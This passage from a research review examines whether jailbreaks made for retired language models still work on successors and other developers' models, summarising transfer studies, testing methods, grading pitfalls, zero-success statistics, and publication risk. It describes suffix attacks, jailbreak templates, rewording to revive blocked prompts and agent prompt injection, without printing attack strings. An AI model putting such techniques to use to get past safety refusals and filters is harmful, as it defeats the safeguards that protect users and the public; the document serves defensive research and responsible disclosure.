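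This is the strongest evidence in the study against treating old jailbreaks as harmless. It is weaker evidence about suffixes, because Luo and Han did not test the template and the suffix separately. The low success rate for bare suffixes on GPT-5.4 mini suggests that the template accounted for most of the jailbreak's success. The combined jailbreak's success rate also varied between models and was only 9% on GPT-4o, so a later version is not necessarily more resistant. Luo and Han tested these models with reasoning mode switched off. On GPT-5.4 mini, their most protective combination of filters and prompt changes reduced the jailbreak's success rate to zero.

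*Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) reports success rates for a different kind of optimised jailbreak, also made on an open model, ranging from 52% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to between 70% and 77% on small models from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. So some computer-optimised jailbreaks do carry over to commercial models, even though bare suffixes have a poor record there.

### Publishing the string and publishing the method

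A suffix on its own is usually of little use to an attacker once its target model is retired. Most current commercial models resist such strings, and a service with a suitable filter can block many of them. The suffix remains somewhat useful where people still run a close relative of the target, a model distilled from it, or an older open-weight model. It is more useful if it has worked on several unrelated models rather than only on its target, or if it is part of a longer prompt, which researchers should judge as a whole.

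Publishing a method for generating suffixes is different from publishing the suffixes themselves, because the method doesn't depend on the retired model. An attacker can run it on any open-weight model, produce many suffixes and keep the few that work on a service still in use. The low average success rate that Meade and colleagues found matters less to someone who can make many attempts.

A large collection of suffixes can be used to train a generator that produces new ones. The generator described in *SALSA* (2026) learned from suffixes made for other models and reached a 100% success rate on three more recent open models. Two of these, Mistral Small 24B and Olmo 3.1 32B, belong to families that supplied none of the training suffixes. The paper acknowledges that perfect scores limit what the results establish, and success on open models doesn't imply success on protected commercial services.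 Still, thousands of individually outdated strings could help someone build such a generator, so the strength of a typical string is a poor measure of the risk of releasing a whole dataset.

Explanations of why suffixes work can also help attackers. Ben-Tov and colleagues used their explanation both to make suffixes up to five times as universal and to weaken them. Ball and colleagues raised the average success rate of new suffixes on Llama 3.2 from about 1.4% to 2.1%, a much smaller gain in absolute terms.

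The basic method has been public since 2023, so attackers learn little about how to make suffixes from a paper that merely applies it to one more model. A substantially better search method could produce new suffixes for models in use today, so the retirement of the model it was tested on has almost no bearing on whether to release it. Retirement can justify releasing a suffix on its own once tests show that it fails on other models.

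## Whether written jailbreaks carry over to later versions and other developers

A written jailbreak should depend less than a suffix does on the quirks of one model, because any capable chat model can read it. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, compared the two kinds by making prompts on the open model Vicuna and trying them on seven other models. Without any jailbreak, the models answered 39% of requests. This rate is high because many models freely answer some of the requests, such as those about political campaigning. The suffix method of Zou and colleagues succeeded on an average of 34% of requests, and five methods that produce readable prompts averaged between 36% and 52%.

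New models from the developers with the strongest safeguards resist most old written jailbreaks. But a jailbreak that fails on every recent model tested from one company can work nearly every time on another company's models.

### Community prompts on early versions of ChatGPT

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online during ChatGPT's first year. They tested 55 of these, drawn from eleven major groups of similar prompts, on three dated snapshots of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The test questions covered 13 forbidden subjects, from malware to legal advice.

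| Version of GPT-3.5 | Plain questions | Average prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The June update left the model about as vulnerable as the March version. On the November version, 39 of the 55 prompts (71%) succeeded less than 10% of the time.

The November version of GPT-3.5 was refusing the jailbreak prompts themselves. It still answered as many plain questions as before, but when Shen and colleagues put harmless questions into the prompts, such as a simple sum, it refused those too. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. Light rewording raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. In a further sample of 129 less common prompts, three still worked more than 80% of the time without rewording.

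Anyone who retested these prompts word for word in November would have thought that most of them no longer worked, but a reader could have made some of them work again with small changes.

Chu and colleagues retested jailbreak methods biweekly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 16 February 2024, the name GPT-3.5 began to refer to a newer version, and all but one of the methods became less effective. The popular community templates lost most of their effect, while the effectiveness of several methods that generate new prompts automatically changed fairly little. Results still fluctuated slightly afterward, even though the version name stayed the same, and the team suspected that OpenAI was still making unannounced changes. The GPT-4 version stayed the same throughout, and only two methods became slightly less effective against it.

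The success rates in these retests may be too high. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried the same grading approach on 330 answers that contained no stock refusal phrase. Fewer than a quarter of the answers graded as successes fully answered the harmful question. Chu and colleagues had found 95% agreement with human graders, but on a random sample of responses, which would have included easily recognised refusals. Overcounting would have inflated the rates both before and after February, so it probably doesn't explain the drop.

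### One template on 23 models

The clearest recent evidence comes from a jailbreak template that a safety researcher wrote in 2025 and has kept private. In 2026 the researcher reported results for 23 models from seven developers: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot, SpaceXAI and Z.ai. The researcher tested every model with the same 179 requests about cyberattacks, explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and did not adapt the template to any model.

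A language model rated each answer from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing it was, and only a 1 counted as a success. A partial answer could still help an attacker, so the success rates may understate the danger.

In reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The researcher ran most of the models with this mode off or at its lowest setting, and again with it set to high. The rates below are for the off or lowest setting unless marked otherwise in the table.

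| Developer | Earlier model | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100% | Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5: 0% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5: 99.4% (23.5% with reasoning) | Kimi K3: about 20% (0% with reasoning) |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: about 96% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 26 of 29 cyber requests (19 with reasoning) |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: about 100% | Muse Spark 1.1: 0% |
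| DeepSeek | R1: about 100% (with reasoning) | V4 Pro: about 100% |

A jailbreak can fail on its original developer's later models and still work on other developers' models. Anthropic has retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the template failed on all three later Claude models. But DeepSeek's models answered nearly every request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of those about cyberattacks. A researcher who had found the jailbreak on 3.7 Sonnet and tested it only on later Claude models would have seen no reason to keep it secret.

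The improvement at Google was smaller and less even. Averaged over both conditions, the jailbreaks' success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro was 57 percentage points higher for cyber requests than for the other subjects. Gemini 3.5 Flash resisted them better, but it still gave several complete harmful answers with reasoning off.

Reasoning usually helped models resist jailbreaks, but not always. In at least 86% of cases, Kimi K3 identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in its written reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained no protection from reasoning and tended to produce more detailed harmful answers. Retesting a model only with reasoning on, or only with it off, could therefore miss a vulnerability in the other mode.

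The template depended on different features in different models. When the researcher removed one part of it, success on Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell by 98 percentage points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered 47% of requests. A fix aimed at the part that matters for one developer's model may therefore do much less for another's.

The researcher ran each model only once in each condition. Even 0 successes in 179 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1.7%, and an attacker can keep trying. The seven developers whose models were tested did not include OpenAI.

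The template was also not a typical jailbreak, because an early draft had worked on three of four leading models in 2025 and the researcher then refined it. The results are a good guide to what a jailbreak can do once it has worked on several developers' models, but they probably overstate the danger from one that has worked only on a single retired model.

### Other retests on newer versions

A larger collection of jailbreaks shows a similar improvement at Anthropic. The company 0DIN pays researchers for jailbreaks and tries its whole catalogue on each new model. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing.

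Hall gives neither the size of the catalogue nor the test for a working jailbreak, so the counts can't be turned into success rates. 0DIN also sells a scanning tool and benefits if customers believe that old jailbreaks threaten new models. It probably defines success loosely. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak on Opus 4.8, which suggests that many of the 91 work on only a narrow range of requests. Still, 11 old jailbreaks worked on the first day, so a new flagship model can't be assumed to block them.

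Huang and colleagues reran 11 published methods on four Llama and eight GPT models, counting an attack as successful only if the model fully answered the harmful question. The methods generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a single family. Some also did much worse than their inventors had reported. These tend to rewrite a request until it no longer asks for the original harmful information, so a model may answer the rewritten request without providing that information. Part of the apparent decline of old jailbreaks may therefore come from stricter scoring.

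A newer version can be easier to jailbreak than the one before it. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) ran three automated attack searches against each of four generations of Google's open Gemma models. The average success rate was 19.0% on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. Every search on Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than every search on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, though three searches per model are too few for statistical significance. Gemma 3 also answered 11.3% of harmful requests sent without an attack, while each of the other generations answered about 5%.

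Progress against jailbreaks can also be limited to one subject. Among the combinations that FAR.AI's expert assembled, ten were universal for biological requests on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. A jailbreak that got a retired model to help with cyberattacks may therefore still work on its successor, even if it fails there on biological requests.

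A model can be easier to jailbreak than its predecessor and still resist the prompts that worked on the predecessor. Mitra replayed each generation's prompts on the other three generations, and only 1.4% to 7.9% produced harmful answers. The replayed prompts included some that had failed on their original model, so these figures don't measure the share of working jailbreaks that carried over. But the replayed prompts did no better than plain requests on Gemma 3 or Gemma 4. On Gemma 4, they succeeded 1.4% to 2.8% of the time, compared with 4.6% for plain requests.

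The contrast with the 23-model template probably comes from how the two sets of prompts were selected. Mitra's search tuned each prompt to one model and rewarded only success on that model. Prompts found this way seem to exploit that model's peculiarities, as highly optimised suffixes do.

### What a shared base model changes

How many jailbreaks a successor inherits depends partly on whether it is built on the same base model as the retired one. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 150 small models. They started from 75 base models, three for each of 25 mixtures of training data. They made two models from each base model, using the same safety training but changing the order of the examples, and tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on the resulting models.

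The team called a prompt reliable if it worked on a model at least nine times in ten. When two models shared a base model, a prompt that was reliable on one was also reliable on the other 75.0% of the time. The figure was 60.9% when the base models had been trained separately on the same data, and 58.7% when the data also differed. Training the base models separately therefore reduced transfer much more than changing the data did.

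Out of 91 jailbreak templates, the one that worked best on a model was also the best on another model with the same base in 67% of pairs. When the base models were trained separately, this fell to 27%.

When a developer retrains its base model and repeats the old safety training, it is hard to predict which jailbreak will work best on the new model, but most of the strongest ones will probably still work. The most effective tenth of prompts on one model worked 93% as often on a model from another training run, and 92% as often when the data differed as well.

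The models in the experiment had at most a billion parameters and no filters, so they differ from commercial models in important ways. Successors also usually get new safety training, which would tend to reduce the vulnerabilities they inherit. The grader counted any answer that was not a refusal as a success, and it missed many refusals. After the team corrected for the grader's errors, the average success rate fell from 52.8% to 27.8%. The comparison between shared and separate base models is more reliable than the rates, because it also held when people graded a sample of the answers.

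### From one developer to another

In 2023, jailbreaks written for one developer's model worked well on most other developers' models. Shen and colleagues took prompts that people had written for ChatGPT and tried them on other companies' models. The best prompt for each model succeeded on 91.0% of questions with Google's PaLM 2, 95.0% with Vicuna and 97.3% with ChatGLM, from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Five prompts succeeded on more than 95% of questions with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

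PaLM 2 answered 12.7% of questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak and 49.3% with the average jailbreak prompt. Across all 13 subjects, the increase was less than 3 points, because the model already answered most questions about subjects such as legal and financial advice without a jailbreak. An average over mild and dangerous requests can therefore hide that jailbreaks transfer well for the dangerous ones.

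Meta's Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 largely resisted a popular template that worked on other developers' models. Chu and colleagues found that it succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5, 88% to PaLM 2 and 62% to GPT-4, but on 13% to Llama 2 and none to Llama 3 or 3.1. The newer private template, however, had a success rate of about 100% on Llama 4 Maverick, so a developer's resistance to one jailbreak is little evidence that its next model will resist another.

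By 2026 the developers differed more in how well their models resisted jailbreaks. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had models that resisted large sets of known techniques or the private template, while others still answered most requests. Whether a jailbreak works now depends more on which company made the model, so transfer between developers is harder to summarise with one average.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes a competition to hijack AI agents, reports similar weaknesses in models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The models in each pair were released close together, so the result applies best to a model's immediate successor.

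*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports a larger gap between generations. In its tests, 2,679 attacks that had each worked on at least one model succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. These figures exaggerate the improvement by an unknown amount, because some of the attacks were chosen for having already worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while none were chosen for having worked on Gemini 3 Pro.

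Less selective collections show much less transfer. *APort Vault* (2026) describes attempts to make AI payment agents send money without permission. It replayed 2,809 attacks on 14 models at the three difficulty levels where the agents had no instruction to comply. Only 83 attacks worked on any model. Of those, 43 worked on exactly one, and a few were considerably more portable, but none worked on more than five.

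As with suffixes, a written jailbreak that nobody has tried on other models will probably fail on most of them, but if it works on even one unrelated developer's model, that is a reason to expect it to work on others.

### What a failed retest can hide

If a jailbreak fails on a newer model, the model itself may have refused or a filter may have intervened. In the 23-model test, Meta's service blocked 114 of the 179 jailbreak requests to Muse Spark 1.1 with reasoning off, and all of them with reasoning on. Llama 4 Maverick had no comparable filter, so it would be wrong to credit better training for the whole fall from about 100% to 0% between the two models.

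The Claude results are mixed in the same way. Anthropic's service returned empty answers to about half of the requests to Opus and Sonnet, which suggests that filters stopped them. It returned none for Haiku 4.5, so the 0% rate there is better evidence that the model itself refused. This isn't certain, because a filter can also return a short refusal.

*JailBound* (2026) raises the same difficulty for transfer between developers. Attacks optimised on Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 14B succeeded about 21% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and considerably more often on several open models from other families. The paper lists filters, model size and differences in training as possible reasons for the gap, but the experiment could not separate their effects. The cause matters because a filter protects only the services that use it, and only while it is in place.

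Developers can also repair old models without announcing it. The private template worked reliably on Grok 4 in the autumn of 2025, but in later tests the Grok models, including older ones, resisted it much better. The researcher had been reporting the jailbreak to developers since September 2025, and SpaceXAI may have acted on the report but has not confirmed doing so. Grok 4.5 gave only one partial harmful answer to the template, but most of the expert's combinations in FAR.AI's tests were universal on that model. The model's resistance to the template did not extend to these other jailbreaks, and a reworded version of the template might also work better than the original.

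Finally, a model may fail to answer because it can't follow the jailbreak. Huang and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes had lower success rates than larger ones because they lost track of complicated instructions and gave useless replies. Chu and colleagues found the same with a technique that disguises requests. It worked on 79% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 76% of requests to GPT-4, but on no more than 21% of requests to any of the other six models. They attribute this to the stronger models' ability to understand the disguised text. A jailbreak that rarely worked on a weak retired model could therefore work better on a capable successor, and a jailbreak's failure on a small open model is poor evidence that a large commercial model is safe from it.

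Grading can also overstate transfer. In Mitra's replays, counting every answer that was not a refusal as a success would have overstated transfer by a factor of 6 to 16, because most of those answers contained nothing harmful. The first version of the paper counted them this way, and the November 2026 revision cut the reported transfer into Gemma 4 from 14–18% to 1.4–2.8%.

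## How to test a particular jailbreak on models still in use

The success rates under "Whether computer-optimised suffixes carry over to other models" and "Whether written jailbreaks carry over to later versions and other developers" range from zero to almost 100%. They can't show whether a particular jailbreak still works, so someone has to try it. One confirmed success shows that it still works on the model tested, but repeated failures only put an upper limit on its success rate, and that limit is often higher than it seems.

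### What predicts transfer

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for measurements that predict which jailbreaks will transfer from one model to another. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, making 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from each of 20 open-weight models. A language model scored each reply from 0 (a refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 1 (a fully helpful answer).

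The team defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as the mean of the ten scores, which measures how reliably it works. They defined its success as the highest score, which measures what an attacker who keeps trying could get. If two replies score 1 and the other eight score 0, the strength is 0.2 and the success is 1.

The team also measured how alike two models are inside, using 10,000 harmless prompts. A model turns each prompt it reads into a long list of numbers, and prompts that it processes in similar ways get similar lists. For every prompt, the team found the 100 other prompts with the closest lists, and recorded each as a link. If A is the set of links in one model and B is the set in the other, then

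similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of links found in both models divided by the number found in at least one. Two models that agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt have a similarity of 50/150, or about 0.33. Values above 0.5 were rare.

For each pair of models, the team checked how well a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. If a jailbreak is strong on one model, there is therefore reason to expect it to work on a highly similar model, though it may also work on a dissimilar one. Similarity and transfer were more closely linked among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

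This measure depends on the order of the jailbreaks, not on how many of them transfer. A well-protected successor could resist nearly all the jailbreaks that worked on the retired model and still fit the pattern, as long as the few that still worked were among the strongest.

Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions. They did this for three pairs of models, and similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one of them. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated.

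*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), the published version of the same study, reports that jailbreaks that give the model a persona transfer far more often than those that put the request into a cipher. A persona jailbreak for a retired model therefore needs a wider test than a cipher jailbreak.

All 20 models were open-weight and from 2024 or earlier, and the team tested them without filters. Outsiders can't calculate the similarity score for a closed model because they can't see its internal numbers. But a developer that has kept a retired model's weights could compare that model with each successor and give the researcher the scores, without revealing how it trained them.

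*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) compares models by their replies alone, so the method also works on closed models. The researchers sent the same prompts to 82 models from 24 providers and measured how similar the replies were in meaning. With 50 prompts instead of the full 2,622, their best method identified the most vulnerable quarter of the models with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Harmless prompts were about as informative as a typical category of harmful ones.

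The method predicts how vulnerable a model is to jailbreaks in general, so it can't replace testing the particular jailbreak. But it could help a researcher decide which models to test first, without sending the jailbreak to anyone.

A researcher can measure a jailbreak's strength on a model only while that model is running, so it is worth saving several replies to each request before the shutdown, with reasoning mode both on and off. The 23-model test had not covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on when Anthropic retired the model, so that result is missing.

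### Choosing the models

Open-weight models are a good place to start, because a researcher can run them on their own computer without showing the prompt to anyone. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) made 30,000 jailbreak prompts for three large open models and tried them on six small ones with about a billion parameters or fewer. The transfer rate varied, but the prompts drew unsafe answers from the small models often enough for the team to build a filter that relies on this transfer.

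If a jailbreak works on a small model that refuses the same request without it, it may work on other models too. A failure tells the tester much less, since small models often can't follow a complicated jailbreak. The next models to try are larger open models that businesses commonly build on.

The test should then cover every model the original developer still serves, not only the recommended replacement. Chang and colleagues found that models with separately trained bases have fewer jailbreaks in common, so the jailbreak's failure on one successor is weaker evidence about another if the developer retrained the base in between.

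Outsiders often don't know which models share a base, but the same experiment suggests a way to find out. The team used the success rates of 50 randomly chosen jailbreak prompts to pick out a model's base from 75 candidates, and was right 98% of the time. The models being matched had received the same safety training apart from the order of the examples, so the method may be less accurate for successors with new safety training. Someone must also have collected the results before the model was retired.

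The last group is the leading models of other developers, including those with a record of weak safeguards. Choosing one model per company is a reasonable start, but a model's developer is an imperfect guide to its behaviour. Helm and colleagues found that a defence developed on one model worked better on models with similar replies than on models from the same provider, though the difference was only about 4%.

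Test results can also depend on how the researcher accesses the model. Filters can differ between a chat app, an API and a cloud provider, so a jailbreak that fails in the app may still work through the API.

### Running the requests

Testers should send each request to each model twice, once plainly and once inside the jailbreak, and compare the results request by request, because totals alone can mislead. Suppose a model answers 20 requests when asked plainly and 30 with the jailbreak. The jailbreak may have unlocked anywhere from ten requests, if the model still answered the original 20, to 30, if it now refused all of those.

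A jailbreak can also make a model more cautious. In the 23-model test, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the 179 plain requests but none of the 179 inside the jailbreak. It gave almost all of those 15 answers because it considered the information public.

One reply per request is not enough to test a jailbreak. Angell and colleagues compared ten replies to each prompt and found that, for nearly one prompt in five, at least one reply got the lowest possible score and another got the highest. A tester who took only one reply to such a prompt could have recorded either a complete failure or a complete success.

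Collecting ten replies to each of 179 requests, with and without the jailbreak, produces 3,580 replies per model, or 7,160 if the researcher tests with reasoning both on and off. A researcher can avoid most of this work by starting with 20 requests. If the jailbreak clearly works on a widely used model, thousands more replies would only make the estimated success rate more precise and produce more harmful text. The researcher needs the larger test only to support a claim that the jailbreak no longer works.

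The notes should record the following for every run:

- the date, the exact model version and the service used;
- the reasoning mode, any standing instructions given to the model and the settings that control randomness;
- which wording of the jailbreak the researcher used;
- whether the model refused, a filter blocked the request or the service returned an error.

The date of a test matters because developers change their safeguards without notice. Timm and colleagues date their results for each model they rank to the week of 13 July 2026. A researcher can keep the wording they tested private and still prove later what it was by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text that would change if the text did.

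### Scoring the replies

Mitra's replays showed that counting every reply that isn't a refusal as a success greatly overstates how well a jailbreak transfers. The judge, whether a person or a program, therefore also has to decide whether the answer would help someone who wanted to do harm.

Automated judges can also miss successful jailbreaks. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared several judges with the majority verdict of human graders on 596 replies. A classifier built to judge jailbreaks found 97.4% of the real successes, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was not a success. Three general chat models used as judges found between 6% and 65% of the successes. A researcher using the worst of them could conclude that a jailbreak rarely works when it usually does.

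False alarms become a bigger problem as the number of replies grows. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes how an attack can appear to succeed by generating many candidates until the judge makes a mistake. FAR.AI's graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as jailbreaks. If those errors were independent, a request that the model refused ten times would have a 21% chance of at least one false success (1 − 0.977^10). Over 179 such requests, a jailbreak that never worked would appear to succeed on about 37.

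People should therefore read every reply the judge labels a success and a random sample of those it labels failures. For dangerous subjects, at least one reader needs enough expertise to tell a working answer from a confident but useless one.

Chang and colleagues provide a good model for this check. Two of them labelled 1,200 replies without knowing which model had written each reply, what the automated judge had decided or how the other person had labelled it. They then settled their disagreements by discussion. Their initial agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so even people who know the subject will disagree about a fair number of replies.

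### What zero successes can prove

Suppose a researcher tries a jailbreak on 179 requests, as in the 23-model test, and it fails every time. If the true success rate were 1.7%, each attempt would fail with probability 0.983, and all 179 would fail with probability 0.983^179, or about 5%. A higher success rate would make 179 failures even less likely, so 1.7% is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. For n independent attempts without a success, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n.

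An attacker can try more than once. At a rate of 1.7%, the chance of at least one success in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.983^10, or about 16%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of attempts.

| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound | Chance of a success in 10 tries at that rate | In 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 45% | over 99% |
| 179 | 1.7% | 16% | 82% |
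| 300 | 1.0% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

These are the worst cases that the data can't rule out, not estimates of the real rate, which may well be zero. To rule out even a one-in-ten chance that an attacker succeeds within 100 tries, a researcher needs to see the jailbreak fail about 3,000 times in a row, far more attempts than most tests include.

The attempts must also be independent, and requests in a jailbreak test seldom are. If a model refuses one request for help with a nerve agent, it will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds little information. The 179 requests covered six subjects. If all the requests on a subject succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to six attempts, and the upper bound would be 39%.

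Results within a group of related requests are usually partly correlated. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of requests in each group and r is the correlation between their results. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 179 requests count as about 33 independent ones and the bound rises from 1.7% to about 9%.

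Repeating the requests doesn't solve this. Sending each of 179 requests ten times produces 1,790 replies, but that doesn't justify lowering the bound to 0.17%, because if the model always refuses a given request, its second to tenth refusals provide no information about other requests. Repeating a request tests whether the model sometimes complies with it, but finding weak spots elsewhere requires new and varied requests.

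An average can hide such weak spots. A rate of 1.7% could mean that each request has the same small chance of success, or that three of the 179 requests work every time and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who wanted one of those three would need only one try.

The bound rises further if the judge misses successes. A bound of 1.7% becomes 2.6% if the judge finds only 65% of successes, as the best of Gao's three chat models did, and about 28% if it finds 6%.

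### Why a working jailbreak may seem to fail

The calculations above apply only to the exact wording tested, and light rewording can make a blocked jailbreak work again, as Shen and colleagues found. Timm and colleagues expected the same problem, so they rewrote most of the public techniques they used.

Testing a jailbreak with only one wording can miss much of a model's vulnerability. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of an automated jailbreak method with three templates. On Mistral 7B, the best template eventually worked on 69% of requests, but at least one of the three worked on 88%, because the templates succeeded on different requests.

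The tester's skill also affects the result. FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations drawn from the same pool of techniques as its expert's, and only 6.3% were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. If someone with little experience rewords a jailbreak a few times and fails, a more skilled attacker might still succeed.

A reasonable test therefore includes the original wording and several variations written by someone who understands why it worked. If all of them fail, the researcher should report what they tried and not claim that the model is safe. Timm and colleagues take this approach with the two models that resisted all their combinations. They estimate the least that an attacker using their method would probably have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, without calling the models secure.

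### Accounts, contracts and the law

Testing a jailbreak on a commercial service usually breaks its rules because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, developers' usage policies prohibit trying to get harmful outputs. Many companies promise not to take action against people who look for security flaws in good faith, but this "safe harbour" may not cover jailbreaks, which companies often exclude from their ordinary security programmes. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends extending the protection to people who test AI systems in good faith.

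A company may suspend the researcher's account partway through a test. It may also apply stricter filters to an account that has sent many suspicious requests. Later refusals would then reflect the account's history, not what a new user would see. The researcher can reduce both risks by asking for written permission and using an account the company knows about. But the company may treat that account differently from an ordinary one, so the researcher should ask whether the usual safeguards still apply.

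Confidentiality agreements may also restrict testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the terms of OpenAI's bounty programme, which cover all prompts, completions and findings. Someone who submitted a jailbreak there and then tried it on a competitor's model would give the competitor the prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unclear whether such agreements allow a participant to tell other affected companies about a jailbreak. A researcher who expects to test a jailbreak widely should find out before signing whether the agreement allows it.

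The replies can also cause legal trouble, since some countries restrict possession of instructions for weapons or attacks. Capping the length of replies limits how much harmful material a test produces. Angell and colleagues set their cap at a few hundred words. However, a judge may underrate an answer that is cut short. Before testing on the most dangerous subjects, a researcher needs legal advice and a plan for storing and deleting the results.

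### Keeping the prompt from leaking

Every test on a commercial service gives the company a copy of the jailbreak. Its staff may read the logs, and a public demonstration site may publish users' conversations. Helm and colleagues reached all 82 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers. Such services are convenient, but they add another company that handles the prompt.

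Scoring can also leak the jailbreak if the judge is a commercial model. The judge needs only the plain request and the reply, so the researcher can leave out the jailbreak, as Angell and colleagues did. The reply may still repeat part of the prompt, which is a reason to run the judge on one's own computer.

If a developer notices the tests, it may block the jailbreak, which protects its users but changes the results of later tests. When a jailbreak works at first and then fails, the first result is the better guide to whether it works on other companies' models, because those models have probably not received the same fix.

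A researcher can avoid much of this exposure by testing open models privately, then using the channels discussed under "What to release, to whom and when" to ask each developer to run the jailbreak on its own models. Developers can test without risking an account ban and can see whether the model or a filter stopped each request. They also have a reason to report that the jailbreak no longer works, so the researcher should ask for the number of requests, the wordings tried and the scoring method.

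## What publication would give an attacker

Publishing a jailbreak that works on a current model may do little harm if attackers already have one that is just as good, or if the developer blocks the published one within days. The relevant measure is the additional harm, which is the harm attackers would do after publication minus the harm they would have done anyway.

### A rough calculation

A simple estimate multiplies three quantities:

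additional harm = chance that the jailbreak works on a capable live model × chance that attackers lack an equally good one × harm possible before a fix

A jailbreak is useful to an attacker only if the model is capable enough to help with the attack. Another jailbreak is equally good if it gets the same help, whether from the same model or a different one.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that the jailbreak works and a 50% chance that attackers have nothing as good. Misuse would cause 10 units of harm a day and the developer would need 10 days to block it, so it could cause 100 units of harm before a fix. The expected additional harm is 0.2 × 0.5 × 100, or 10 units. The table shows how this result changes when one estimate is much lower or higher and the others stay the same.

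| Estimate that changes | Low value | Additional harm | High value | Additional harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the jailbreak works | 1% | 0.5 | 100% | 50 |
| Chance that attackers lack an equally good one | 5% | 1 | 95% | 19 |
| Time before a fix | 1 day | 1 | 365 days | 365 |

The time before a fix changes the answer most. The ranges and starting values are both invented, but there is a general reason to expect this result. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so a 20% chance can rise at most fivefold and a 50% chance can only double, whereas a fix can take any length of time or never come.

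If any of the three quantities is close to zero, the additional harm is small unless another is very large. A researcher may therefore need only one good reason to think publication is safe, but has to be confident in that reason.

The calculation is crude. Attackers may do most of their damage in the first few days, and an average can hide a small chance of disaster. The estimates also depend on each other, because a jailbreak is most likely to work on weakly protected models, which attackers can already jailbreak. Doing the calculation for each live model is better than using industry-wide averages.

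### What attackers can already find

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard gives some idea of whether attackers already have an equally good jailbreak. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 random combinations from a pool of 67 techniques and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak this way.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 |
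| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than about $14,000 |

A new jailbreak that works on Claude Fable 5 could give most attackers something they can't easily find for themselves, while one that works only on Grok 4.5 would save a capable attacker very little effort. F5 (2026), a security company, ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in its August index. Fable 5 came first for capability as well as security, so a jailbreak for it might provide help that attackers can't get from any easier target.

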